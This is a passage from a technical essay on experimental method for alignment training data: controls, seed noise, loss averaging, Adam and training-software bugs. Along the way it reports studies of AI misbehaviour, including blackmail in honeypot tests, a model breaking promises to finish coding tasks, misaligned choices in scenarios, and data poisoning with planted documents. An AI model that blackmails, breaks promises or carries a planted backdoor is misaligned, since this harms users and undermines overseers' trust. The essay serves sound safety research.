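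Another experiment had a closer control. The researchers added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to their earlier documents and compared the result with training on the earlier documents alone. Blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. More text of any kind might have helped too, but probably not this much. In a separate run, over 300 million tokens of mixed documents reduced blackmail from just over 60% to 25%, a factor of about 2.4. If every additional token lowers the rate by the same proportion, 30 million more would lower it by a factor of only about 1.1. (The estimate would be too low if the first documents have the largest effect.)

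The stories therefore seem to have helped because of their content, but it is unclear which part of the content mattered. The researchers wrote them to show an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm in hard conversations. They think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

### Controls with unrelated or opposite documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of control that the story experiment lacked. The paper studied midtraining, which is training on documents between pretraining and SFT. It used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a fairness charter, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated documents.

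The researchers then trained all the models on the same general chat data and on 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter's crew was also the cheaper one. They tested the models on cases where it was not. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, 5% after the documents about price and 37% after the unrelated documents, which served as the control. The control shows that the model already leaned towards the cheaper crew, and that the charter documents raised its rate of choosing the charter's crew by 53 points while the price documents lowered it by 32. Without the control, the researchers would have seen only the total gap of 85 points.

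Documents with the opposite message are useful because they share a topic with the documents under test. In an experiment on honesty by Højmark and colleagues, one set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. They then measured how often a model broke an explicit promise to finish a coding task. An early checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task 40% of the time after the first set and 24% after the second.

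Both rates were well below the rate with no documents. A researcher with only that baseline would have concluded that telling a model its grader rewards task completion makes it keep more promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty and promises more salient. Comparing the two sets with each other removes this shared effect and leaves a 16-point difference due to the message. Anthropic's stories might also have had such a shared effect.

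Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used both addition and substitution. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and repeated other text to restore the original length. For two others, they kept all the web text and added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

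| Model | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Longer training doesn't explain the last row, because the model in the third row was trained for just as long. The filtered model's result is a little harder to interpret, because its training data contained less text about AI and also repeated some ordinary text.

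The researchers then gave all four models the same SFT and preference training. Afterwards, even the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on the original web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. The result is a second case in which documents with opposite messages changed a model's behaviour in the same direction.

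### Share of the mixture or number of examples

A safety set of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the mixture as the rest grows. Whether it loses its effect depends partly on the batch size.

Take 1,000 safety examples and batches of 100, with all examples about equally long. Among 9,000 other examples, an average batch contains 10 safety examples, and an epoch takes 100 steps. Among 99,000 others, an average batch contains only one, but there are 1,000 steps. Each update follows the average gradient of its batch, so the total push from the safety data is roughly

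$$\sum_{\text{steps}} \eta\,\frac{n_s}{B}\,\bar{g}_s = \frac{\eta\,N_s}{B}\,\bar{g}_s$$

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size, n_s the number of safety examples in a batch, N_s the number in the whole dataset, and ḡ_s their average gradient. The size of the rest of the mixture has dropped out. With a fixed batch size, then, the number of examples should matter more than their share. But if the developer makes the batches ten times larger to keep training at 100 steps, the push falls to a tenth. The formula also ignores any effect of the other data on the same behaviour.

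Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to make a model misbehave, supports the view that the number of documents matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that roughly the same number of planted documents was enough across models and datasets of different sizes. The study found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

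In other cases, a dataset's share of the training mixture can be decisive. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with 320,000 invented biographies and tested how many of the facts a model with 70 million parameters could recall. The model recalled almost none when the biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and its recall improved steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, it still recalled almost nothing even after training long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times.

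They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A small model stores whatever reduces its average loss most, and a rare fact reduces it less than a common pattern in web text. Larger models have room for facts that make up a smaller share of the training data. Training on a random subset of the biographies also helped, because the biographies' total share stayed the same and each remaining fact therefore appeared more often.

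The two findings are compatible because a planted behaviour is a single pattern that takes little capacity to learn, whereas the biographies contain over a million separate facts. A general disposition, such as admitting mistakes, is probably more like the planted behaviour, and detailed knowledge of a long constitution more like the biographies.

The rest of the mixture can also weaken the effect of the safety data. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 sample assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the charter and the price favored different crews and the clerk chose the cheaper one. The model trained on charter documents then chose the charter's crew 13% of the time instead of 90%. The 164 examples had such a large effect because the other 8,028 fitted either motive and so did not counteract them. In an ordinary chat mixture, however, the assistant complies with nearly every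 request, so a fixed number of refusals may lose some of its effect as the mixture grows, even at a fixed batch size.

### One learning rate for every dataset

Researchers usually train all arms with the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues, who found that a slight change in the rate could reverse the ranking of two pretraining datasets, explain why with an approximation for a single update:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell$$

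ℓ is the loss on the training data, ℓ_val is the loss on the validation data, and H measures how sharply the validation loss curves. The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction. The second is usually the harm from moving too far in that direction. It scales with the square of the learning rate, so it matters mainly at high rates.

Suppose the improvement from one update is 10η − 400η² for dataset C and 8η − 100η² for dataset D.

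| Learning rate | Improvement from C | Improvement from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Best for each dataset | 0.063 | 0.160 |

Dataset C does better than dataset D at the lower learning rate and worse at the higher one, even though each comparison uses the same rate for both. When each dataset is trained at its own best rate, D does much better.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each dataset shows which one can produce the better model, while using a shared rate shows which works better in a particular training process, which is sometimes what a developer needs to know. Someone adding a small safety set to a huge mixture won't change the learning rate to suit it, so the test should use the real run's rate.

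Tuning every arm takes a lot of compute. To save compute in pretraining comparisons, Wang and colleagues suggest training small models at a very low learning rate, a tenth to a hundredth of the usual one. They ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at the low ones.

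The approximation alone doesn't guarantee this. In the table, C scores best at the lowest rate but not after tuning. Wang and colleagues prove a version of their claim for a simple type of model, but their evidence for language models comes from experiments with single-epoch pretraining of models with up to a billion parameters. The method may not suit SFT on long reasoning traces, because a low learning rate prolongs the early dip in scores that Ren and colleagues found, and a researcher might compare datasets during that dip.

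### How large a difference has to be

Two runs on identical data give different results if their random seeds differ, because the seed affects things like the order of the training examples. The Tülu 3 team trained its 8-billion-parameter model with five seeds and its 70-billion-parameter model with three. Average benchmark scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the smaller model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the larger one. A researcher who trained the larger model once on each of two equally good datasets could easily have found a two-point difference between them.

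A common statistical rule counts a difference between two averages as real if it exceeds

$$t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs per dataset, and t is a factor that keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The factor is larger when s comes from only a few runs. The Tülu 3 scores give an s of 0.13 points for the smaller model and 1.33 for the larger one. If other datasets vary as much, the minimum differences are as follows.

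| Runs per dataset | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 0.2 points | 2 points |

The 8-point figure is so large partly because three runs give a very rough estimate of s. Still, the larger model clearly varied more, so researchers shouldn't assume that the noise they measure on a small model applies to a large one.

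The Tülu 3 team also trained the smaller model without one part of its data at a time. The average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9 without real user conversations, and to 58.0 without the safety data. But 60.1 was the best of the five seeds, and the mean was 59.9, so a fairer estimate of the drops is 1.0 and 1.9 points, both still above half a point. For the larger model, the best of three seeds was 1.1 points above the mean.

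Tuning can produce the same bias. If a researcher tries ten learning rates for a new dataset and one for the control, the best of the ten will probably be partly lucky. At the larger model's level of noise, luck alone would be worth about 2 points, even if the learning rate made no difference. Each arm should get the same number of attempts, and the winning settings should get a fresh run with a new seed. (A control can also look weak because of faults in the training software.)

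Single behaviours can vary much more than averages over many benchmarks, which hide some of the noise. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, but their control models give some idea of the variation. The table shows how often two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 chose the charter's crew, after different amounts of midtraining and the original sample assignments.

| Midtraining tokens | 12B, unrelated documents | 12B, charter documents | 27B, unrelated documents | 27B, charter documents |
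|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21% | 18% | – | – |
| 5 million | 29% | 39% | 40% | 48% |
| 19 million | 18% | 49% | 32% | 46% |
| 50 million | 22% | 65% | 26% | 62% |
| 190 million | – | – | 43% | 75% |

The larger control model's results range from 26% to 43%, with no steady trend as the amount of unrelated text grows. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, which gives a sampling error of about one point, too small to explain that range. The differences probably come mostly from training, and more test questions wouldn't reduce them.

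The charter documents' 8-point lead on the larger model at 5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence. Their 43-point lead on the smaller model at 50 million tokens is much stronger evidence, especially because the lead grew with every increase in the amount of text. Anthropic's reduction in blackmail from 65% to 19% is about as large, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

When a researcher can do only a few repeated runs, the control should get more of them than any single dataset, because random error in the control's results affects every comparison. With four datasets and one control, the most efficient split gives the control about twice as many runs as each dataset.

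## Averaging the loss per token or per sequence

Two training runs with the same data, batch size and learning rate can give the same example very different influence if one averages the loss per token and the other per sequence.

### A family of averages

Suppose example i has n_i supervised tokens, and ℓ_{i,t} is the loss on its token t. The summed loss of the example is

$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \ell_{i,t}$$

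Per-token averaging adds up these sums over the batch and divides by the total number of supervised tokens. Per-sequence averaging divides each sum by the example's own length first, and then averages over the B examples in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Both are weighted averages of the examples' mean losses, S_i/n_i. Per-sequence averaging gives each mean the same weight, and per-token averaging gives it a weight proportional to the example's length. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, writes the two as members of one family:

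$$\mathcal{L}_a = \sum_i \frac{n_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,a}} \cdot \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Setting a = 1 gives per-token averaging and a = 0 gives per-sequence averaging. At a = 1/2, an example's weight grows with the square root of its length, so an example 16 times as long counts four times as much. The table shows the result for a batch with one chat of 400 supervised tokens and one transcript of 4,000.

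| Averaging | a | Weight of the chat | Weight of the transcript | Weight of a chat token relative to a transcript token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token | 1 | 9% | 91% | 1 |
| Square-root | 1/2 | 24% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Per-sequence | 0 | 50% | 50% | 10 |

The choice of average also changes the reported loss. If the mean loss is 1.0 on the chat and 0.5 on the transcript, the same model on the same batch has a loss of 0.55, 0.62 or 0.75, depending on the average. Loss curves from runs with different averages are therefore not comparable.

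The value of a makes no difference if all the examples in a batch have the same length. This is usually true in pretraining because the software fills every sequence to the maximum length. In SFT, lengths can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### What counts as one piece of evidence

The usual argument for per-token averaging is that, over the whole dataset, it is maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model. A model assigns a probability to a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss on a response as the negative logarithm of that product, which is the summed loss S. If the examples are independent, the loss for a dataset is the sum over its examples, and the weights that minimise it make the data as probable as possible.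 Dividing by the total number of tokens doesn't change which weights those are. The argument doesn't require the tokens within a response to be independent, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account.

Other values of a distort the frequencies that the model learns. Suppose half of the answers to a type of question end after 100 tokens and half continue to 1,000, and nothing in the first 99 tokens distinguishes them. With per-token averaging, the model learns a 50% probability that the answer ends there, as in the data. With per-sequence averaging, a token in a short answer has ten times the weight of a token in a long one, and the probability that minimises the loss is 10/11, or 91%. With square-root weighting, it is 76%. A model trained with per-sequence averaging therefore tends to write shorter answers than those in its data.

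But the developer of an alignment dataset may not want to reproduce its frequencies. If each example demonstrates how to behave in one situation, the number of situations matters more than the number of words. In a batch containing a 50-token refusal and a 4,000-token debugging transcript, per-token averaging gives the refusal about 1% of the weight, while per-sequence averaging gives it half. The refusal may be the only example of its kind, while much of the transcript repeats things the model can already do.

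Weighting sequences equally is also a problem when the long example contains many decisions. If the transcript includes 20, per-sequence averaging gives all 20 together the same weight as the single refusal.

A result from the statistics of surveys connects the two positions. Suppose every example provides evidence about the same general disposition, such as honesty, and the evidence from any two tokens in one example has a correlation of ρ. The most precise overall estimate gives an example with n tokens a weight proportional to

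$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0, every token is new evidence and the weight is n, as in per-token averaging. If ρ is 1, the whole example contains no more evidence than one token, and all examples count equally. Even a small correlation changes the weights a lot. The 400-token chat should get 26% of the weight if ρ is 0.001 and 45% if ρ is 0.01. The formula is only a rough guide to training, because examples also teach different things, but some correlation is very likely. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024), a paper on selecting training data, points out that the tokens in one text are related in meaning, so their gradients are unlikely to be independent.

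### How the average can reverse a comparison

Suppose a developer has 9,000 ordinary chats with 400 supervised tokens each and wants to know which of two safety sets to add. One set has 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each. The other has 100 agentic transcripts of 4,000 tokens each, in which the assistant resists a temptation. If the batches are large enough to reflect the whole mixture, each safety set would have the following share of the loss weight.

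| Averaging | Refusals in the first mixture | Transcripts in the second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| Square-root | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Per-sequence | 10.0% | 1.1% |

If both kinds of safety data are equally effective at equal weight, the transcripts will look better with per-token averaging and the refusals will look better with per-sequence averaging, so two laboratories that average differently could compare the same files and recommend different datasets.

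An experiment with speech data shows that the choice of average can decide such a question. In *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether filling each batch with recordings of similar length during the first epoch helps a model with 87 million parameters predict tokens that stand for short pieces of recorded speech. It seemed to help with the ordinary loss, which divides by the number of tokens in the batch. They then divided by the same constant in every batch, so that each token had the same weight throughout training. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, averaged over eight random seeds.

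| Loss | Random batches | Batches grouped by length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged within each batch | 31.857 | 31.682 | −0.175 |
| Same weight for every token | 31.856 | 31.880 | +0.024 |

The benefit of grouping disappeared, and the remaining difference of 0.024 was not statistically significant. The reason is that the ordinary loss divides by the number of tokens in the batch. Batches of only short recordings contain fewer tokens, so each token in them received a larger weight. In random batches, the token totals varied by only about 4%, and changing the loss made no difference.

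The effect is small, about half a percent of the perplexity, and appeared with only one of three ways of turning speech into tokens. The other two produced sequences of nearly equal length, so the effect should be absent there if the token weights caused it. The experiment did not directly test alignment data, but it is a controlled case in which a conclusion about how to arrange the data depended on how the loss was averaged.

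### Averaging over small groups

Song and colleagues' result also means that per-token averaging weights tokens equally only within a group of examples that share a denominator. As the groups get smaller, it gets closer to per-sequence averaging, and the two are the same when each group has one example.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of 400-token chats and 4,000-token transcripts. The software groups them at random, averages the loss over the tokens in each group, and weights every group equally.

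| Examples per group | Average weight of the chats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 32 | 9.5% |
| Whole dataset | 9.1% |

In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mixed average, which training software can also produce by accident when it splits a batch to save memory. They trained Mistral-7B both to answer instructions and to turn texts into lists of numbers for search. Each step used 256 instruction examples. One run averaged the loss per token within 8 groups of 32 examples, then averaged the 8 results. Another used 64 groups of 4.

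The model trained with groups of 32 won 74.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and the model trained with groups of 4 won 67.6%. Their median answer lengths were 941 and 865, so smaller groups made the answers about 8% shorter. The calculation about when an answer ends predicts a change in this direction.

It is less clear that the answers became worse. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that this version of AlpacaEval favors longer answers and does not adjust for length. The 7-point drop is about three times the sampling error for a test with 805 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. But they report only one score per setting and no length-adjusted scores for this comparison.

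Per-sequence averaging can do better on tests that don't reward length. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it was common in instruction tuning because it can improve scores on tasks where the model picks from given options. Correct answers to these tasks are short, and per-sequence averaging gives short answers more weight than per-token averaging does. A comparison of the two therefore needs tests that reward length, tests that don't, and a measurement of output length.

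### Square-root weighting

Some developers have settled on a compromise. Bie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.0-Uni*, trained a diffusion model for text and images on about 60 million SFT examples, whose lengths differed by up to two orders of magnitude. They argue that long examples dominate the gradient with per-token averaging, and that per-sequence averaging encourages brevity. They multiply each example's summed loss by the inverse square root of its number of supervised tokens:

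$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j S_j}{\sum_j \beta_j}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}}$$

S_j is n_j times the mean loss, so β_j S_j is √n_j times the mean loss. Longer examples therefore get more weight, despite the inverse square root in β_j. The relative weights within a batch match those of the square-root average (a = 1/2), ignoring a factor that depends on how many tokens the training process hides. The denominator, however, differs from the one in the general family. If every example in a batch has n tokens, this loss is n times the mean loss, so a batch of long examples produces a larger loss than a batch of short ones. Between batches, the formula is therefore closer to a per-token sum.

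*Youtu-VL 2.0* tested square-root weighting directly. It used per-token averaging in the earlier stages of pretraining and switched to square-root weighting in the last, when sequences reached 256,000 tokens. Before switching, it trained one version of the model with each method on 100 billion tokens at that length. Both versions divided by totals for the entire batch across all devices, which avoids the problem of small groups.

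| Tests | Change with square-root weighting |
|---|---|
| Text, overall | 0.00 |
| Knowledge | +0.20 |
| Maths and reasoning | −0.07 |
| Code | −0.29 |
| Images and text, overall | +0.73 |
| Locating objects in images | +3.93 |
| Long texts, overall | +0.46 |

Nearly all of the gain on images came from locating objects. The answers to such tasks are often just a few coordinates, so the extra weight on short examples may well explain the gain, although the developers did not test which lengths were responsible. Performance on long texts improved slightly even though long examples had less weight, but differences of a few tenths of a point could be random variation between runs. The comparison also did not include per-sequence averaging.

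This evidence comes from pretraining, where the model learns from enormous amounts of varied text. It gives some reason to think that square-root weighting won't harm general abilities. It doesn't show whether the weighting would make a refusal more reliable, because none of the tests measured that kind of behaviour.

### Why short examples have larger gradients

With per-sequence averaging, every example has the same weight in the loss, but a short example usually still has a larger gradient. This causes a problem for methods that select data by its estimated influence. These methods rely on the first term of Wang and colleagues' approximation for a single update, according to which training on an example helps with a validation example roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. A researcher can score every example by this dot product and keep those with the highest scores.

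The score depends on the direction of the gradient and also on its size. Xia and colleagues found that when the loss is an average over an example's tokens, the gradient shrinks as the response gets longer. A simple model explains why. If each token's gradient is a shared part g plus independent noise with variance σ², the average over n tokens has an expected squared size of

$$\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

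The noise cancels out in long examples but not in short ones. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, but the trend appeared in all their datasets, and the Adam optimiser's updates also shrank with length.

To see how much this matters, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, once using the dot product and once using the cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each selection and on a random 5%. The table gives the test score, with the average length of the selected examples in brackets.

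| Test | Random | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

The dot product picked very short examples for every test, and training on them did slightly worse than training on randomly selected examples on two of the three. For BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning, cosine similarity picked examples more than five times as long. Xia and colleagues suggest that training only on short sequences keeps a model from learning to write long answers.

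But length can't be the whole explanation. For MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, both methods picked short examples, and cosine similarity still led by nearly three points. The gradient's size probably distorts the dot product in other ways too, for instance by giving noisy examples higher scores than others of similar length.

This bias affects comparisons of selection methods that match the number of examples. The cosine selection for BBH had about five times as much text as the dot-product selection, so part of its lead may come from having more tokens. A researcher should also calculate the scores with the same averaging as the training run. If training averages the loss per token, a long example contributes its summed gradient, which normally grows with length, and a score based on the example's average loss will underestimate that contribution.

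### Loss weights and updates under Adam

A weight of 9% in the loss does not mean that an example causes 9% of the change in the model. With plain gradient descent, the example's contribution to an update is its loss weight times its gradient, so the size of the gradient matters as well. The Adam optimiser adds a further complication. It changes each of the model's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}$$

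where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives all weights updates of roughly similar size, whether their gradients are large or small.

Suppose training repeats the batch with one chat and one transcript, using per-token averaging. Suppose also that the chat affects only model weight X, the transcript affects only model weight Y, and the two mean losses have gradients of equal size. The combined gradient is then 0.09 times that size for X and 0.91 times that size for Y, so plain gradient descent moves Y ten times as far as X. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own typical size and moves both equally far, so the chat causes half of the total movement with 9% of the loss weight.

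Suppose the two examples pull a third weight, Z, in opposite directions. The combined gradient is 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 in the transcript's direction, so Adam moves Z that way at full speed and the chat has almost no effect. With per-sequence averaging, the two pulls would cancel and Z would not move. The loss weight therefore matters most where examples conflict. A small share of the loss can be enough to teach a behaviour that nothing else in the mixture opposes, but it isn't enough when the rest of the mixture trains against that behaviour.

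In Song and colleagues' grouped batches, tokens in the shortest recordings had on average 2.87 times the loss weight of tokens in the longest. They warn against treating such figures as ratios of updates, since Adam's updates also depend on its running averages, so short recordings may have had more or less than 2.87 times the influence per token. Their evidence that the weighting mattered is that perplexity changed when they removed it, which doesn't depend on any estimate of influence.

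Adam also cancels any constant factor in the loss. If a researcher multiplies every loss by 0.4, m and √v both shrink to 0.4 of their former size, and the update stays practically the same. A factor that varies from batch to batch doesn't cancel, because v changes too slowly to match it. Dividing by each batch's token count could therefore affect Song and colleagues' results, even though they trained with a version of Adam.

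### Weights for prompt tokens

So far, every supervised token in an example has had the same weight, and the prompt has had none. A researcher can also give the prompt some weight, λ_p, and the response another, λ_r. The usual practice is λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. If an example has P prompt tokens and R response tokens, the prompt's share of the loss weight is

$$\frac{\lambda_p P}{\lambda_p P + \lambda_r R}$$

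Shi and colleagues tested giving the prompt and the response full weight in the loss. This helped most when the prompts were long and the responses short, or when there were few examples. On one dataset of this kind, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.4% to 9.8%, while on LIMA it stayed at 33%. They think that loss on the prompts prevents overfitting when the responses contain too little text to learn from. In support of this, models trained with prompt loss had a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new data. Across seven training sets, the average score on safety tests, which covered truthfulness, toxicity and ethics, rose for four and fell for three.

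Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied both weights in steps of 0.2. They fine-tuned five models on each of three datasets with 35 settings, for 525 runs in total. The usual setting did not have the best average score across five benchmarks for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting gave an average relative improvement of 6.55% over it.

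These figures probably make the usual setting look worse than it is. If the 30 settings that trained on responses were equally good and the winner were picked by chance, the usual one would still have about a 60% chance of not winning in any of the 15 combinations. Choosing the best of 35 settings on the reported benchmarks also inflates the gain, just as tuning one arm more than another does. The gain was below 5% in nine combinations and between 10% and about 20% in the other six.

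One of the smaller gains gives an idea of the noise. For Mistral-7B on the Tülu 2 data, the best setting, like the usual one, put no weight on the prompt. It differed only in putting a lower weight on the response, which scales the loss by a constant factor that Adam would cancel almost completely. If the runs used Adam, as is normal in fine-tuning, they should have been nearly equivalent, yet they scored 64.7 and 63.7.

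The next stage of training gives a fairer estimate. Chatterjee and colleagues trained every model further on human or AI preferences between answers. The settings that had scored best before this stage still led the usual one by 2.44% afterwards. Because the researchers had picked these settings before the new runs, luck in the earlier runs should explain less of this lead, although the benchmarks were the same.

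The two studies' findings also conflict on when prompt weight helps. Shi and colleagues found larger benefits with long prompts and short responses, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight was higher for datasets whose responses were long relative to their prompts. The latter correlation comes from only three datasets, so the evidence from Shi and colleagues is stronger.

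With agentic transcripts, even a low prompt weight can have a large effect, because the "prompt" includes everything the assistant did not write. The table shows that text's share of the loss weight at λ_p = 0.2 and λ_r = 1, using the supervised shares of the *TrajLong* transcripts.

| Data | Supervised share of the tokens | Share of the loss weight on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a 100-token question and a 400-token answer | 80% | 5% |
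| Coding transcripts | 22.5% | 41% |
| Search transcripts | 9.8% | 65% |

A prompt weight that barely changes training on chats would make a model trained on the search transcripts learn mainly to predict web pages. A researcher who compares chats with transcripts should therefore keep the prompt weight at zero, or choose a separate value for each dataset so that the prompt's share of the loss weight is the same in both.

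## Averaging errors in training software

A researcher who chooses per-token averaging may not get it. Several widely used training programs averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those results, which gives tokens unequal weights that depend on how the software split the batch.

### How the mean of means arises

The Tülu 3 team explains the error with a batch of two examples. Let S₁ and S₂ be their summed losses and n₁ and n₂ their numbers of supervised tokens. If the software processes both examples together, the loss is

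$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and every token has the same weight. If it processes them one at a time, it divides each sum by that example's own length first, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1} + \frac{S_2}{n_2}\right)$$

Now every example has the same weight, although the data and the batch size are unchanged.

The same thing happens when several GPUs share a batch. Each GPU averages the loss over its own tokens, and then the GPUs average their gradients. The batch therefore ends up in K groups, where K is the number of GPUs times the number of micro-batches on each. A token in group k should have a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of supervised tokens in the whole batch. Its actual weight is 1/(K n_k), where n_k is the number in its group, so the error multiplies its weight by

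$$\frac{N}{K\,n_k} = \frac{\bar{n}}{n_k}$$

where n̄ is the average number of supervised tokens per group. A token in a group with half the average number counts double.

Take again the dataset with equal numbers of 400-token chats and 4,000-token transcripts, now with an update after every 64 examples.

| GPUs | Examples per micro-batch | Micro-batches per GPU | Groups | Average weight of the chats |
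|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 64 | 50% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 50% |

A paper could truthfully report a batch size of 64 for every row. But moving the run in the second row to 64 GPUs would raise the weight of the chats from 11% to 50%, and so would reducing the micro-batch size to save memory.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traces the error to code written for pretraining, where all groups have equal token counts and the mean of means is correct. In SFT, packing makes the number of processed tokens nearly equal across groups, but the number of supervised tokens can still differ. A packed sequence full of tool output has far fewer supervised tokens than one full of long answers.

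### The fixes of October 2024

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) dates the discovery of the error to 2021. Benjamin Marie found it again in October 2024, and Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, publicised it. Unsloth's developers trained with an effective batch size of 16, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. The runs should have had the same loss, but those with more micro-batches had higher loss.

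Removing the denominator from the loss made all the curves match. Adding up the gradients at higher precision made no difference, although a popular theory had attributed the mismatch to rounding errors in that sum. The averaging error also affected the trained model. As the number of micro-batches grew, the distance between the resulting LoRA weights and those from the undivided batch rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286. Unsloth's fix, which counts the tokens in the whole batch before dividing, cut the discrepancy by more than a factor of ten.

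(Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher. The proof assumes that every text has the same summed loss, which makes short texts harder per token. If the short texts in a dataset are easier per token, the faulty loss will usually be lower.)

Hugging Face corrected its training software within days. The Tülu 3 team had found the problem independently, when models trained with its own program scored differently from models trained elsewhere, such as on Google's TPU chips. The team switched to a summed loss. Because a summed loss has no denominator, it gives the same gradient however the software splits the batch.

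A summed loss is thousands of times larger than an average, so the learning rate needed retuning. Adam cancels most of a constant factor, but with a summed loss, a batch with twice as many supervised tokens also produces a larger gradient. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the Tülu 2 mixture with both kinds of loss and several learning rates, and a summed loss with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. Weighting every token equally had also generally given better results on the team's early mixtures.

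### Was it really an error?

One commenter on NHacker Next's *Bugs in LLM Training*, a discussion page about Unsloth's post, called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug" because it gave every example equal weight. Per-sequence averaging is a legitimate choice.

Another commenter replied that nobody had made this choice. The commenter argued that per-token averaging maximises the probability of the data, while the faulty version raises some probabilities to a power above one and others to a power below one, "fairly arbitrarily". The reply is convincing, because the mean of means gives examples equal weight only when each group holds one. In larger groups, an example's weight depends on what it is grouped with, and no one would design a weighting that way. In groups of two, for instance, a 400-token chat gets half of its group's weight if its partner is another 400-token chat, and an eleventh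 if its partner is a 4,000-token transcript.

A researcher who wants to weight examples equally can specify this in NVIDIA's NeMo RL. According to *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, each loss function must be defined as per-token or per-sequence. The software then divides by the number of tokens or sequences in the whole batch, so the result of either choice doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

### Weak baselines in research on reasoning

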